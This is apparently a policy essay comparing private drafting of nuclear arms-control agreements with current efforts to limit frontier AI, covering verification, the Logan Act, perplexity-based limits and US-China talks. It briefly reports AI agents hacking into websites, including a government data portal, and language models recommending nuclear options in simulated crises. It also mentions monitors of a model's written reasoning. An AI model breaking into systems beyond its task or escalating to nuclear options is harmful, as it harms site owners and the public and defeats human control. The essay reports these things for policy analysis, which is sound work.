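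In May 1972, at the summit where they signed the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union also adopted twelve "basic principles" for their relations. They promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* says the declaration "papered over" the interests that divided them and was bound to disappoint. The treaty limited what each government could build, but a government could break most of the declaration without admitting it.

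Ambiguity is most dangerous when one party is ready to act on its own interpretation. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously warned Iraq of "serious consequences" if it did not disarm. Four months later the United States and Britain invaded, claiming the Council had authorized force, which France and Russia denied. Byers finds both readings plausible and thinks the Council's members knowingly left the text ambiguous. No court had the power to choose between the readings, just as none is likely to settle what "overriding risk" means in the Arms Trade Treaty.

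### When details come first

Some drafters discovered what they wanted only by going through the details. The consultants of 1946 expected to rely on inspection until they worked out what it would involve. If they had published principles in their first week, they would have endorsed a system they later considered hopeless.

On the test ban, the superpowers acted on a principle before they had settled its terms. They stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated, but doubts about whether anyone could detect cheating troubled the talks, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The negotiators of 1963 succeeded by limiting the ban to what they could already verify.

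A principle can also fail years later, when a government looks closely at the terms. In 2006 the United States rejected the verifiable treaty on weapons material that the General Assembly had wanted since 1993, and proposed one without verification. It had concluded that effective inspections would be so extensive that they could harm "core national security interests" (quoted by the Acronym Institute), and so costly that many countries would hesitate. That conclusion may have suited the Bush administration, but if it was right, thirteen years of agreement on the word "verifiable" had hidden the main difficulty.

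Negotiation researchers have a method for starting with the details, in which a third party listens to both sides and drafts a single text. Neither side has to defend the text, so both can criticize it, and the drafter revises until no further improvement seems possible. Wagner credits the method to Louis Sohn, who had written the complete disarmament plan of 1958 with Grenville Clark. At Camp David in 1978, President Carter took 23 drafts and 13 days to reach a text that Egypt and Israel accepted.

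A private group could write such a draft, but it could not question both leaders between drafts, as Carter could, or finally ask them to accept the text or go home without an agreement. Scher and colleagues had no Chinese government official to tell them which of their fifteen articles was unacceptable. Wagner also warns that a single text can focus attention on details too early.

The cases suggest that private drafters should publish principles short enough for a minister to support, but should first write out enough of the agreement's terms to know whether those principles can work. The arms trade campaigners came closest to this, since they had a draft convention before they wrote their Global Principles.

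### What eleven cases cannot show

Five of the eleven cases in the table ended in a treaty, but that share probably overstates how often private drafting succeeds. People remember the cases that led somewhere, and nobody has a full list of the plans that lawyers and physicists sent to foreign ministries without getting an answer. If there were 90 such plans, the success rate would fall from 45 per cent to 5. The cases also influenced each other. The landmine treaty encouraged campaigners to try the same approach on nuclear weapons, and Costa Rica sponsored private texts on both nuclear weapons and the arms trade.

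Comparing drafts that start with principles to drafts that start with details is harder still, because drafters do not choose between them at random. They tend to settle for principles when governments disagree too much to discuss terms. If those principles then fail, the cause may be that disagreement rather than the decision to start with principles. Likewise, governments that are arguing about the number of inspections are probably already closer to agreement.

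Even a single success can support opposite theories. Wagner cites Camp David as an example of both Sohn's method, which starts from a draft, and Zartman's, which starts from a formula, in this case peace for territory. Explanations of the hostages convention differ too. John McDonald, an American diplomat who took part, thought it succeeded because the 36 countries finally met in private, with no records and nobody to make speeches to. Byers stresses what the text left unsaid. Both explanations may be right, but one case cannot show how much each factor contributed.

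Governments may also have acted for their own reasons. The United States proposed a halt to producing weapons material in the 1950s, when it had more than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union refused. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union proposed a halt and the United States refused. After the Cold War both had more than they needed, and both supported a treaty in the hope of restraining other countries, though the idea had hardly changed in forty years. Anyone who published principles on the subject in 1992 might reasonably have thought that they had persuaded the General Assembly, which adopted the goal a year later.

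## Arguments for and against private initiative

The eleven cases are too few to show whether private drafting usually works, so both sides rely mostly on general arguments. Supporters say outsiders can do things that diplomats cannot, such as discuss a concession before any government has decided to make it. Critics ask who chose the drafters, who pays them and how much they can know about a rival's weapons.

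### Concessions that commit nobody

A diplomat who mentions a figure makes a concession, even if the other side offers nothing in return. Kennedy and Khrushchev quarrelled over a figure that Arthur Dean may never have mentioned. Supporters argue that because a private person cannot commit a government, private talks are a low-risk way to learn which concessions might lead to a deal.

But someone who has no power to make a concession usually cannot say whether his government would make it. Khrushchev mistook the Pugwash scientists' agreement on the black boxes for a sign that the governments were close to a deal. A supporter of private initiative could reply that the misunderstanding took only a few letters to clear up, while the idea of the black boxes outlasted the negotiations. The episode suggests that private talks suit technical questions better than bargaining. A seismologist can judge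 whether a sealed station would reveal tampering, but not how many inspections the Senate would want.

Private contacts may also continue when official ones stop. Governments break off talks to punish a rival or to look firm at home, even though the weapons remain and misunderstandings become more likely. A professor's trip is less embarrassing than a minister's, so leaders can allow it. In 1967 the United States was bombing North Vietnam and had no diplomatic relations with it. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, learned through a Pugwash meeting in Paris that a French colleague had a friend who knew Ho Chi Minh, and the two Frenchmen travelled to Hanoi as go-betweens that summer.

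The attempt failed in October. A sceptic would say that the two governments lacked acceptable terms, not a messenger, and that a dictatorship can stop its professors from travelling as easily as its diplomats. Both points are fair, but such contacts require few resources, and nobody knows beforehand when a messenger will be the only thing missing. Kissinger had the Johnson administration's approval, without which he might have been breaking the law.

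### The Logan Act

In 1798 George Logan, a Pennsylvania doctor and political opponent of President Adams, sailed to France on his own initiative to calm a naval conflict. Congress responded with the Logan Act of 1799. The Act forbids American citizens to correspond with a foreign government without authority in order to influence it in a dispute with the United States, or "to defeat the measures of the United States". The maximum penalty is three years in prison.

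No court has convicted anyone under the Logan Act, although a court-martial once convicted an airman of a similar offence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Logan Act* (2020) describes the only two known indictments. In 1803 a grand jury charged a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article in favour of an alliance between France and an independent western America. In 1852 another grand jury charged Jonas Levy, who had written to Mexico's president urging him to reject a treaty about a railway for which Levy held a rival permit. Prosecutors dropped the case against Levy because the president would not hand over the letter.

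Doubt about whether the Act is constitutional is probably one reason for this neglect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018). The Act restricts speech based on its content, and in 1964 a federal judge called the words "defeat" and "measures" vague. The Justice Department supported repeal in 1978. By 2020 its lawyers had concluded that the Act was valid and enforceable, but a court might disagree, since those lawyers work for the executive branch, whose power the Act protects.

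Even on their reading, the Logan Act poses no risk to most private drafters. Americans may publish what they like about foreign policy, so Forsberg's Call and MIRI's draft treaty are safe. An open letter to a foreign leader is normally lawful too, unless the writer is trying to start an exchange. Private meetings carry more risk, because the Act covers any specific matter that is the subject of diplomacy with the United States, even friendly diplomacy. A person can break it by writing a letter that nobody answers. An American who privately urged Chinese officials to reject a particular American proposal on AI would be at risk, but one who only explained to them how tamper-resistant chips work probably would not be.

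The government can also give permission, which has no set form. The U.S. Department of Justice counts an invitation to join an official mission, or a passport approved for a stated purpose, as permission. By that standard, the export licence that NRDC received for its seismometers in 1986 looks much like permission.

Officials have mostly used the Logan Act to stop people from travelling or writing. In 1917 the State Department refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a peace conference in Stockholm and warned that going would violate the Act, but said it would not use the Act against unofficial conferences that discussed peace "in the abstract". In 1947 Leo Szilard asked to send Stalin a letter about ending the Cold War, did not get permission, and published the letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* instead.

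Politicians and commentators also use the Act to make accusations. When Barack Obama met Canada's prime minister in Toronto in 2026, some of President Trump's supporters said he had broken it. Hindustan Times' *Why Obama's Canada visit, Carney meeting is not a Logan Act violation* argued that he was there to give a speech and had negotiated nothing. A private drafter today is probably more likely to face hostile publicity and legal fees than prison.

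### Starting early and knowing the technology

Weapons are easier to restrict before armies depend on them, but officials seldom have time for weapons that do not exist yet, so somebody outside government has to begin. Shaw and colleagues call such early restriction "anticipatory arms control". They think AI needs it because consensus diplomacy discourages quick action and AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design regulations.

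People who draft early have to guess. Denaturing, one of the Franck group's suggestions, turned out to be of limited use, and later campaigners dropped the Berlin statement's ceilings. A wrong guess in a private paper does little harm, since its authors can publish a better one the next year, whereas amending a treaty takes the consent of many governments. A more serious concern is that starting early may not bring early restraint. Seventeen years after ICRAC began work, there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons.

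Supporters also argue that specialists should write at least the first draft. Few ministries employ many people who understand how a frontier model works, and officials who do not understand it may write rules that miss dangerous cases or forbid harmless ones. Shaw and colleagues say that few people are qualified to judge the security consequences of the most powerful models, and that competition to hire them is great. Ministries pay civil-service salaries, so they will presumably fail to hire most of these people.

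But a specialist in one subject can miss a problem in another. Kennedy complained that the Americans who endorsed the black boxes included no seismologist. Shaw and colleagues concede that AI developers, governments and security experts each understand only part of the problem, and want a standing forum where the three groups can meet. Such a forum would help, although many of the people who know frontier AI best work for companies that sell it.

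Private groups can also put a neglected subject on the agenda. Diplomats spend most of their limited time on what other governments raise, so a subject that no government gains by raising may wait for decades. Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, credits NGOs with putting landmines on the arms-control agenda and then getting states to act. He was close to the subject, having lost both legs to a mine in Somalia and helped found an organization for survivors. But his account fits the dates, since the campaign began four years before Canada's invitation.

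Attention is scarce, however, and a campaign that wins it may take it from a worse problem. Rifles kill many more people than mines do, but a ban on mines is easier to explain, and mine victims, such as children who have lost a leg, are easier to photograph. Supporters can reply that governments' own agendas are no fairer, because they reflect what powerful states want to discuss. The argument that private groups are useful for raising a subject, even if diplomats write the whole treaty, has the best evidence of any argument for private initiative, partly because it is the most modest.

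### Whom the campaigners represent

In September 1997, while governments were finishing the landmine treaty, Lloyd Axworthy told campaigners in Oslo that civil society was helping to build "a profound democratization of international politics", according to *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*. At the treaty's signing, Jody Williams said that NGOs together were "a superpower", according to Prospect's *The backlash against NGOs*, which asks whether anyone should welcome a superpower made up of interest groups "accountable only to themselves".

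The best-known critic of these claims is Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor who had earlier run Human Rights Watch's arms division. The argument of Anderson (2000), in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, is roughly this:

1. Democratic processes are local, and there can be none at the global level.
2. The NGOs at Ottawa did not come "from below", and no worldwide public had chosen them.
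3. A process that gives such groups more influence over law therefore strengthens a transnational elite at the expense of local democracy.

Beier makes a related complaint that the landmine campaign gained much of its legitimacy from the idea that it expressed global civil society, but lacked voices from many of the most heavily mined areas. The question also arises outside arms control. According to Glasius (2006), civil society's part in founding the International Criminal Court was almost unprecedented in treaty negotiations, second only to its part in the landmine ban.

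Defenders of NGOs mostly accept that these organizations are unelected but deny that this matters much. Schmitz, in *International NGOs*, replies to Anderson that NGOs' legitimacy rests only partly on a claim to represent people, and that how they speak for others is what counts. Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, calls the question of who elected Oxfam "beside the point" and would rather ask whether NGOs misuse their power.

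Her opening example shows why that may be the better question. Two NGOs led support for a 2010 American law that requires companies to show that their minerals do not fuel the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. An elected Congress passed it, but the Congolese miners whose livelihoods it affected could not vote for Congress or for the NGOs. Elections within either NGO would not have protected the miners, and it would have helped them more if someone had checked whether the NGOs understood what the law would do to mining towns.

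Anderson is right about Axworthy's boast, but his argument is much weaker against private drafting itself. No landmine campaigner could vote at Oslo, and the treaty binds only countries whose own governments accepted it. Anderson and Rieff (2005) later attacked inflated claims for global civil society in *'Global Civil Society'*, where they discuss competence and efficiency as measures of success. Drafters should welcome those measures, because whether a definition of a landmine closes the loophole doesn't depend on who wrote it.

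A more practical problem is that private texts tend to suit the people who paid for them or helped draft them. Drafters need donors, donors pay for causes they like, and people who were not invited cannot object to a clause. The clearest example in the cases is Harold Willens, the donor who removed social spending from California's freeze question. His decision may have saved the measure, but voters who cared about social spending had no say in it.

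The usual answer is that governments have patrons too, including arms manufacturers, and that a private group can publish its list of donors and invite criticism. This answer would be more convincing if more groups did so. It is still unclear who funded several of the eleven cases.

### What outsiders cannot see

Governments do not want a treaty if they cannot tell whether a rival is cheating, and they keep secret much of what they know about detecting cheating. A private drafter therefore cannot be sure which limits are verifiable. The ABM Treaty of 1972 relied on spy satellites that the American government did not publicly acknowledge until 1978, so an outsider in the 1960s had to guess what they could see. MIRI's drafters face the same difficulty, because they expect intelligence agencies to find hidden chips but cannot know how good the agencies are at it.

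AI makes the guessing harder. Shaw and colleagues cite the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint is harder to arrange when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. A rival that finds a data centre learns very little about what its owner is doing inside.

Outsiders can sometimes collect their own evidence, as NRDC did in Kazakhstan. Access to secrets also does not guarantee good judgement. In 2003 the American and British governments had secret intelligence about Iraq's weapons and were still wrong about them. Secrecy is a good reason for private drafters to leave the details of verification open until officials can check them, but it is a weak reason to stop drafting.

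### Experts who are less free than their colleagues

Soviet scientists at Pugwash were much less free than the Americans to disagree with their government, so critics inferred that any compromise between the scientists would be closer to what Moscow wanted than a bargain between the two governments would be. The same worry applies to AI dialogues with Chinese scientists, since it would be unwise for them to criticize their government's AI policy as openly as Western participants can criticize theirs.

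An American scientist's concession did not bind Washington, however, and on missile defence it was the Soviet scientists who changed their minds. The stronger form of the worry is that American voters could use a joint statement to put pressure on their government, while Soviet citizens had no comparable way to pressure theirs. The freeze campaign filled Central Park and won state ballot measures, but campaigners could not put such a measure to Soviet voters.

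Forsberg largely answered the objection that such principles would restrain only one side by proposing a verified halt by both the United States and the Soviet Union. If Soviet leaders had refused inspection, the United States would not have had to stop alone. Vague principles give much less protection, because an elected government may feel obliged to follow them in full while its rival only claims to follow them.

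### Absent states and hardened officials

Governments that have nothing to give up are the easiest to persuade, and under majority rules they can adopt a treaty without the states that have the weapons. Critics conclude that private campaigns will tend to produce treaties that those states ignore. They can also argue that such treaties may leave the countries that obey them weaker than their neighbours, which is roughly why Poland and Finland left the landmine treaty.

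Campaigners reply that a ban stigmatizes the weapon. So far, this argument has held up better for landmines and cluster bombs than for nuclear weapons. One quick way to judge a new treaty is to count how many of its first fifty signatories would have to change anything.

A prominent private text can also make official opposition harder to reverse. A popular campaign can force a minister to reject publicly an idea he might otherwise have come to accept, and retreating from a public refusal is humiliating. On the day that 122 states adopted the nuclear ban treaty, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join it. Later governments in those countries would have to repudiate that statement to sign.

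All three would surely have refused anyway, so the campaign affected only how firmly they refused. The nuclear freeze movement led Reagan to speak more carefully about nuclear war, though he fought its proposal. Publicity can apparently make a government more opposed to a particular text and still shift its position on the subject. Quiet talks like Pugwash avoid this added opposition, but their participants give up most of their means of pressure.

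### Sharing the work with governments

Many of these weaknesses come from working without officials, so drafters and governments have tried several ways of combining their efforts.

| Arrangement | Example | What the drafters gain | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments appoint an independent panel | The consultants of 1946 | Access to officials, laboratories and sometimes secrets | The freedom to choose the question |
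| A state sponsors a private text | Costa Rica and the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention | A place in official proceedings | Control of the wording |
| Officials attend private talks | Soviet officials at the Doty group in 1967 | A direct route to decision-makers | Some frankness |

The newest panel is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 researchers and published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) contrasts it with a G7 meeting in June where heads of state met technology executives. She wants the panel to establish the evidence in public and a separate UN dialogue to turn it into directions for policymakers. Finlay was leading part of that dialogue and runs a non-profit that large technology companies founded, so she has a stake in both the UN process and the industry.

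Her case for openness is convincing for evidence, which improves when outsiders can criticize it. It is less convincing for bargaining, because people find it easier to change their minds in private, as the hostages convention and the Pugwash meetings suggest. A panel that publishes everything can tell governments what a model can do, but it is poorly suited to finding out what China would accept in return for inspections.

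Official appointment can also make experts' findings harder to revise. In the summer of 1958, experts chosen by eight governments met in Geneva and agreed in under two months on a network of about 180 stations to detect nuclear tests. Soon afterwards, new American data showed that the network would identify fewer explosions than the experts had thought. Private scientists could have published a correction, but these findings had become a diplomatic position, and the Soviet government refused to reopen them.

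State sponsorship has the best record of the three arrangements. The landmine and arms trade campaigns both got their treaties after friendly governments took up the work, and diplomats rewrote both texts. Sponsorship also addresses part of Anderson's complaint, because citizens can vote out the sponsoring government if they dislike its proposal. But a sponsor may have little power, and Costa Rica's support could not bring any nuclear-armed state into negotiations.

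Official observers are most useful when the powerful states are unwilling to sponsor anything. An observer can warn the drafters that a clause touches on a secret or that his minister would never accept it, without endorsing the rest. Participants may speak less freely in front of him, so it makes sense to invite him to only some sessions. For Americans meeting foreign officials, he could also convey the government's permission, which would settle any doubt about the Logan Act.

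## Which nuclear-era lessons hold for frontier AI

People who draft AI agreements borrow freely from nuclear history. MIRI's researchers modelled an article on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the founders of IDAIS modelled it on Pugwash. Such borrowing makes sense only where AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that determined the nuclear outcomes. The resemblance is weak in what inspectors would have to count.

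### Chips are a poor substitute for uranium

The consultants of 1946 built their plan around uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it. The amount of material a bomb needs also stays roughly fixed over time. If an average warhead takes about 4 kilograms of plutonium, 40 missing kilograms would be enough for about ten warheads, both now and in 2050.

Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. A few companies make the best ones, so officials could count them as they leave the factory. But the number needed to train a given model keeps falling, which also weakens MIRI's limits. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, 1,000 chips could in two years train a model that now takes 9,000, so an inspector who can safely ignore 1,000 missing chips today could not do so then. Unlike plutonium, which keeps for thousands of years, chips wear out after some years of heavy use, so a hidden stock shrinks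 unless somebody replaces them.

A trained model is much harder to count because it is a file. A thief can make a thousand copies without removing the original, and once a company has released a model for public download, no government can collect the copies. An algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics that an engineer remembers.

Shaw and colleagues doubt that counting objects is the right approach. They expect AI's most important effects to come through the systems it changes. In their view, the danger depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions people let it shape. For example, a model that is harmless in a tax office could be alarming in a missile-warning centre. This argument works well for military uses but less well for hacking, where a sufficiently capable model is dangerous in many people's hands.

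### Training runs leave little to detect

In 1963 the superpowers could ban most kinds of nuclear test without inspectors because their own instruments would detect a violation. They left out underground tests, which were harder to verify from a distance. Nearly all AI training presents a similar problem. Training a frontier model uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat, so a satellite can find the building, but a data centre that runs an existing model for customers looks much the same.

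Outsiders learn more about a model after its training ends. Anyone can test a released model, and the victim of a break-in can sometimes trace it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks online, hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A government may therefore first learn of a rival's dangerous model from an accident. A country's first nuclear test also reveals a bomb only after the country has built it, but building an arsenal then takes years, while copying a model is quick.

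### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 article on "dual-use deception" offers the most useful theory of why some technologies resist arms control. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, and that alone does not prevent an agreement. The trouble comes from two further properties, which Shaw and colleagues think AI has "in spades". The argument goes roughly like this:

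1. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look very closely to catch a cheat.
2. If the technology is deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy, inspectors who look closely will also learn other secrets.
3. When both are true, any inspection thorough enough to catch a rival would reveal more than a government is willing to show.

Uranium meets both conditions fairly well. Fuel for most power stations is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb material is usually around 90 per cent, so an inspector can tell from a sample which one a plant is making. Enrichment plants are also few and are separate from the rest of the economy.

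AI does badly on both. Suppose a data centre serves a bank and a navy. To find out whether anyone there is training a forbidden model, inspectors would need to know what its computers are running, which could expose the bank's customer records and the navy's plans. Zorin raised the same problem in 1961 when he refused to let inspectors look at retained missiles. Only the armed forces had secrets to lose then, but with AI every business that rents the computers also has a reason to object.

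Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people often overstate such obstacles. It points out that some AI standards and tests are already public because the technology comes largely from private companies. An agreement can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme. This would help the people who write an agreement, but it does little for those who check compliance. Both governments would know how to examine a model, but they couldn't use a public test to find out whether the other had a model it never submitted.

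### What the two governments fear

American and Soviet officials disagreed for years about missile defence, but both were trying to avoid nuclear war, as their successors still are. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

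The leaders' statements on AI are further apart. In Shenzhen that week, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", as reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Washington afterward, he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his own abbreviation for AI. Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, but War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the Chinese government also sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. An American official who worries about runaway agents and a Chinese official who worries about political criticism could sign the same sentence on AI safety and mean different things by it.

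The two governments agree more about accidents, since neither wants an inaccurate report to lead to an unintended war. War on the Rocks describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026. It also cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

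Even if the two governments came to fear the same things, they would still have a stronger reason to keep developing AI than their predecessors had to keep building nuclear weapons. Governments get most of the benefit of nuclear weapons without using them, but they expect daily use of AI to make their countries richer and their armies better. Restraint would therefore mean giving up some of those gains every day.

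### Six years at AI's pace

The test ban of August 1963 came six years after the first Pugwash meeting in July 1957. IDAIS scientists first met in October 2023, so at the same pace they could expect a treaty in autumn 2029.

METR, an American research group, estimates how fast AI is improving by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finding how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It estimates that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months for recent models. Over six years, the length would grow more than a thousandfold at the slower rate and about 260,000-fold at the faster one.

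Neither estimate is reliable enough to plan around. They differ by only three months, but their projections differ by a factor of about 200 after six years, and no one knows whether either trend will last that long. A model that can finish a long programming task may also be bad at work that is hard to grade. But even on the slower estimate, a careful description of current AI systems written at the start of negotiations would be long out of date by the end.

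Perry World House replies that military risks depend on how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, and that they absorb it slowly. They have to rewrite their training, doctrine and routines before a new model changes how they fight. It expects that agreements reached now would cover capabilities that remain in flux for years rather than months. This seems right for nuclear command systems, which governments replace slowly and cautiously. But a criminal can use a new model to break into a hospital's computer systems without going through that slow process.

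### Companies own the technology

The largest difference is who owns the technology. In 1946 the American government owned the country's bombs and the plants that made material for them, so it could have given them up if it had agreed to. Frontier AI belongs mostly to companies. A president who signs an agreement to limit it must then make the companies comply, and may need their engineers to explain what compliance involves.

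Some of these engineers and their employers have begun to propose limits themselves. In July 2026 staff at AI companies wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Much like Franck's group in 1945, they were employees with views about what their employers were building. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later wrote an essay with nearly the same title.

The most specific proposal came on 22 November from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he suggested that companies compare their models by a measure called perplexity and base common limits partly on it.

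A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the token that actually comes next, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which in this example is 0.69.

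The scores below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column is calculated from them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical chance given to the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully in steps |
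| 0.76 | 47% | Answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more surprises in the last range of scores and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also warns that AI could help produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in training "as soon as 2027", faster than researchers learn to monitor the results.

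He therefore wants companies to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before they cross it. For example, they might have to develop a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. His proposal sets out principles and a unit of measurement, but he gave no figure for the first limit and no date, according to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

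The unit avoids the main weakness of MIRI's limits on computing power, because a score of 0.70 means the same thing however little computation a model needed to reach it. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred the unit to compute for this reason.

It also has a serious gap, because perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. If the companies had set a limit just beyond GPT-4 in 2023, it would have allowed the entire development of models that reason at length.

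Pachocki acknowledges this, and adds that companies test their models on different texts, which makes the scores hard to compare. OpenAI, for example, uses a sample of its own code. A company bound by a limit would also have a reason to understate its model's ability, which it could do by testing on unfamiliar text. Someone outside the companies would have to choose the text and run the test.

### Whether companies can write fair rules

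One argument for letting companies draft the rules is that only they have the figures. Outsiders could only guess at OpenAI's scores until the company published them in November, which also let its competitors see where it stood. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the disclosure and hoped other companies would follow. Another argument is that companies can act immediately, because they don't need ratification to stop training a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the company's essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

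The argument against letting companies draft the rules is that a company will tend to choose a rule it can live with. Pachocki's measure leaves out the later stages of training, where OpenAI made most of its progress for almost three years. Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, but according to Mowshowitz it has not named a concrete alternative. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic, which has shareholders to consider, or the developers of downloadable models would accept OpenAI's measure. Sceptics can also point out that Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which made stricter laws more likely, and that an industry that writes its own limits first may hope to avoid such laws.

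A defender could point out that no nuclear treaty had impartial authors either. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the ABM Treaty about their own missiles, but each had a strong reason to catch the other cheating, and that mattered more than fairness. AI companies are rivals too, and one would probably be glad to report another for crossing a limit. But they would all prefer loose limits to tight ones. In the United States, they might also need protection from antitrust law before they could agree to hold back their products.

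The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 shows the problem on a larger scale. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, the accord emphasizes self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding". None of its six signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) is Chinese.

It makes sense for companies to supply the measurements, but somebody else should set the limits and, even more importantly, decide when a company has earned the right to exceed them. Pachocki's milestone is an improvement in monitoring, and a company that has spent billions on its next model will be inclined to judge the improvement sufficient.

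### The official talks

The American and Chinese governments have moved faster than sceptics expected, though mostly towards further talks. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two governments could notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the talks as the countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had discussed AI in May 2024.

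Days later in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold the next exchange by November. The two governments published similar accounts, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese government wrote "AI". This wording does not mean that they agreed to discuss the AI systems MIRI wants to ban.

Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation,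 according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The next day Bessent told an interviewer that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). This would be the two governments' broadest understanding yet on military AI, since their 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA points out that no written statement from the summit included it. Neither government has explained which actions are "major", how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would check, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

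Trump added on the same day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI because it "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The rivalry continued, and China objected when the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

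Military officers are also talking about accidents in general. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on dangerous encounters met in Shanghai later that month. A memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump was due to meet Xi again in December.

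### Confidence-building instead of arms control

War on the Rocks argues that people should judge the September agreements as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and show each other what they are doing, so that neither starts a war by mistake. They do not limit weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline in 1963, and the Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two governments agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea. President Obama used the successor to the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

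An AI channel could do something similar after an accidental break-in, as Jiang's proposed hotline was meant to. But Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. A stolen model, a break-in and a market crash might all qualify, and each would need a different official to respond.

Governments can easily abandon confidence-building measures. In 2023 Russia said it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under one such arrangement in Europe. Governments can also end up holding talks for their own sake. Even then, a government that suddenly stops answering gives its rival a useful warning.

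Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He may be right, but the hotline and the test ban were both agreed in 1963, so confidence-building measures do not rule out arms control. The understanding on military decisions already goes a little beyond confidence-building, because it would forbid something. If the governments wrote it down, it would be a red line, but without verification.

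### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson | Nuclear-era case | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Start with limits you can already verify | Test ban, 1963 | Yes, though at present that covers little beyond chip production and released models |
| Control the scarce material | 1946 plan | In part, because the amount needed keeps falling |
| Use distant sensors instead of inspectors | ABM Treaty, 1972 | No, because they cannot show what a chip is computing |
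| Write limits that last for decades | ABM Treaty | No for computing power; in part for rules on human control |
| Bring experts from rival countries together early | Pugwash | Yes, if the people who build the models take part |
| Take years to persuade the other side | Missile defence, 1964 to 1972 | In part, since armies change slowly but models do not |
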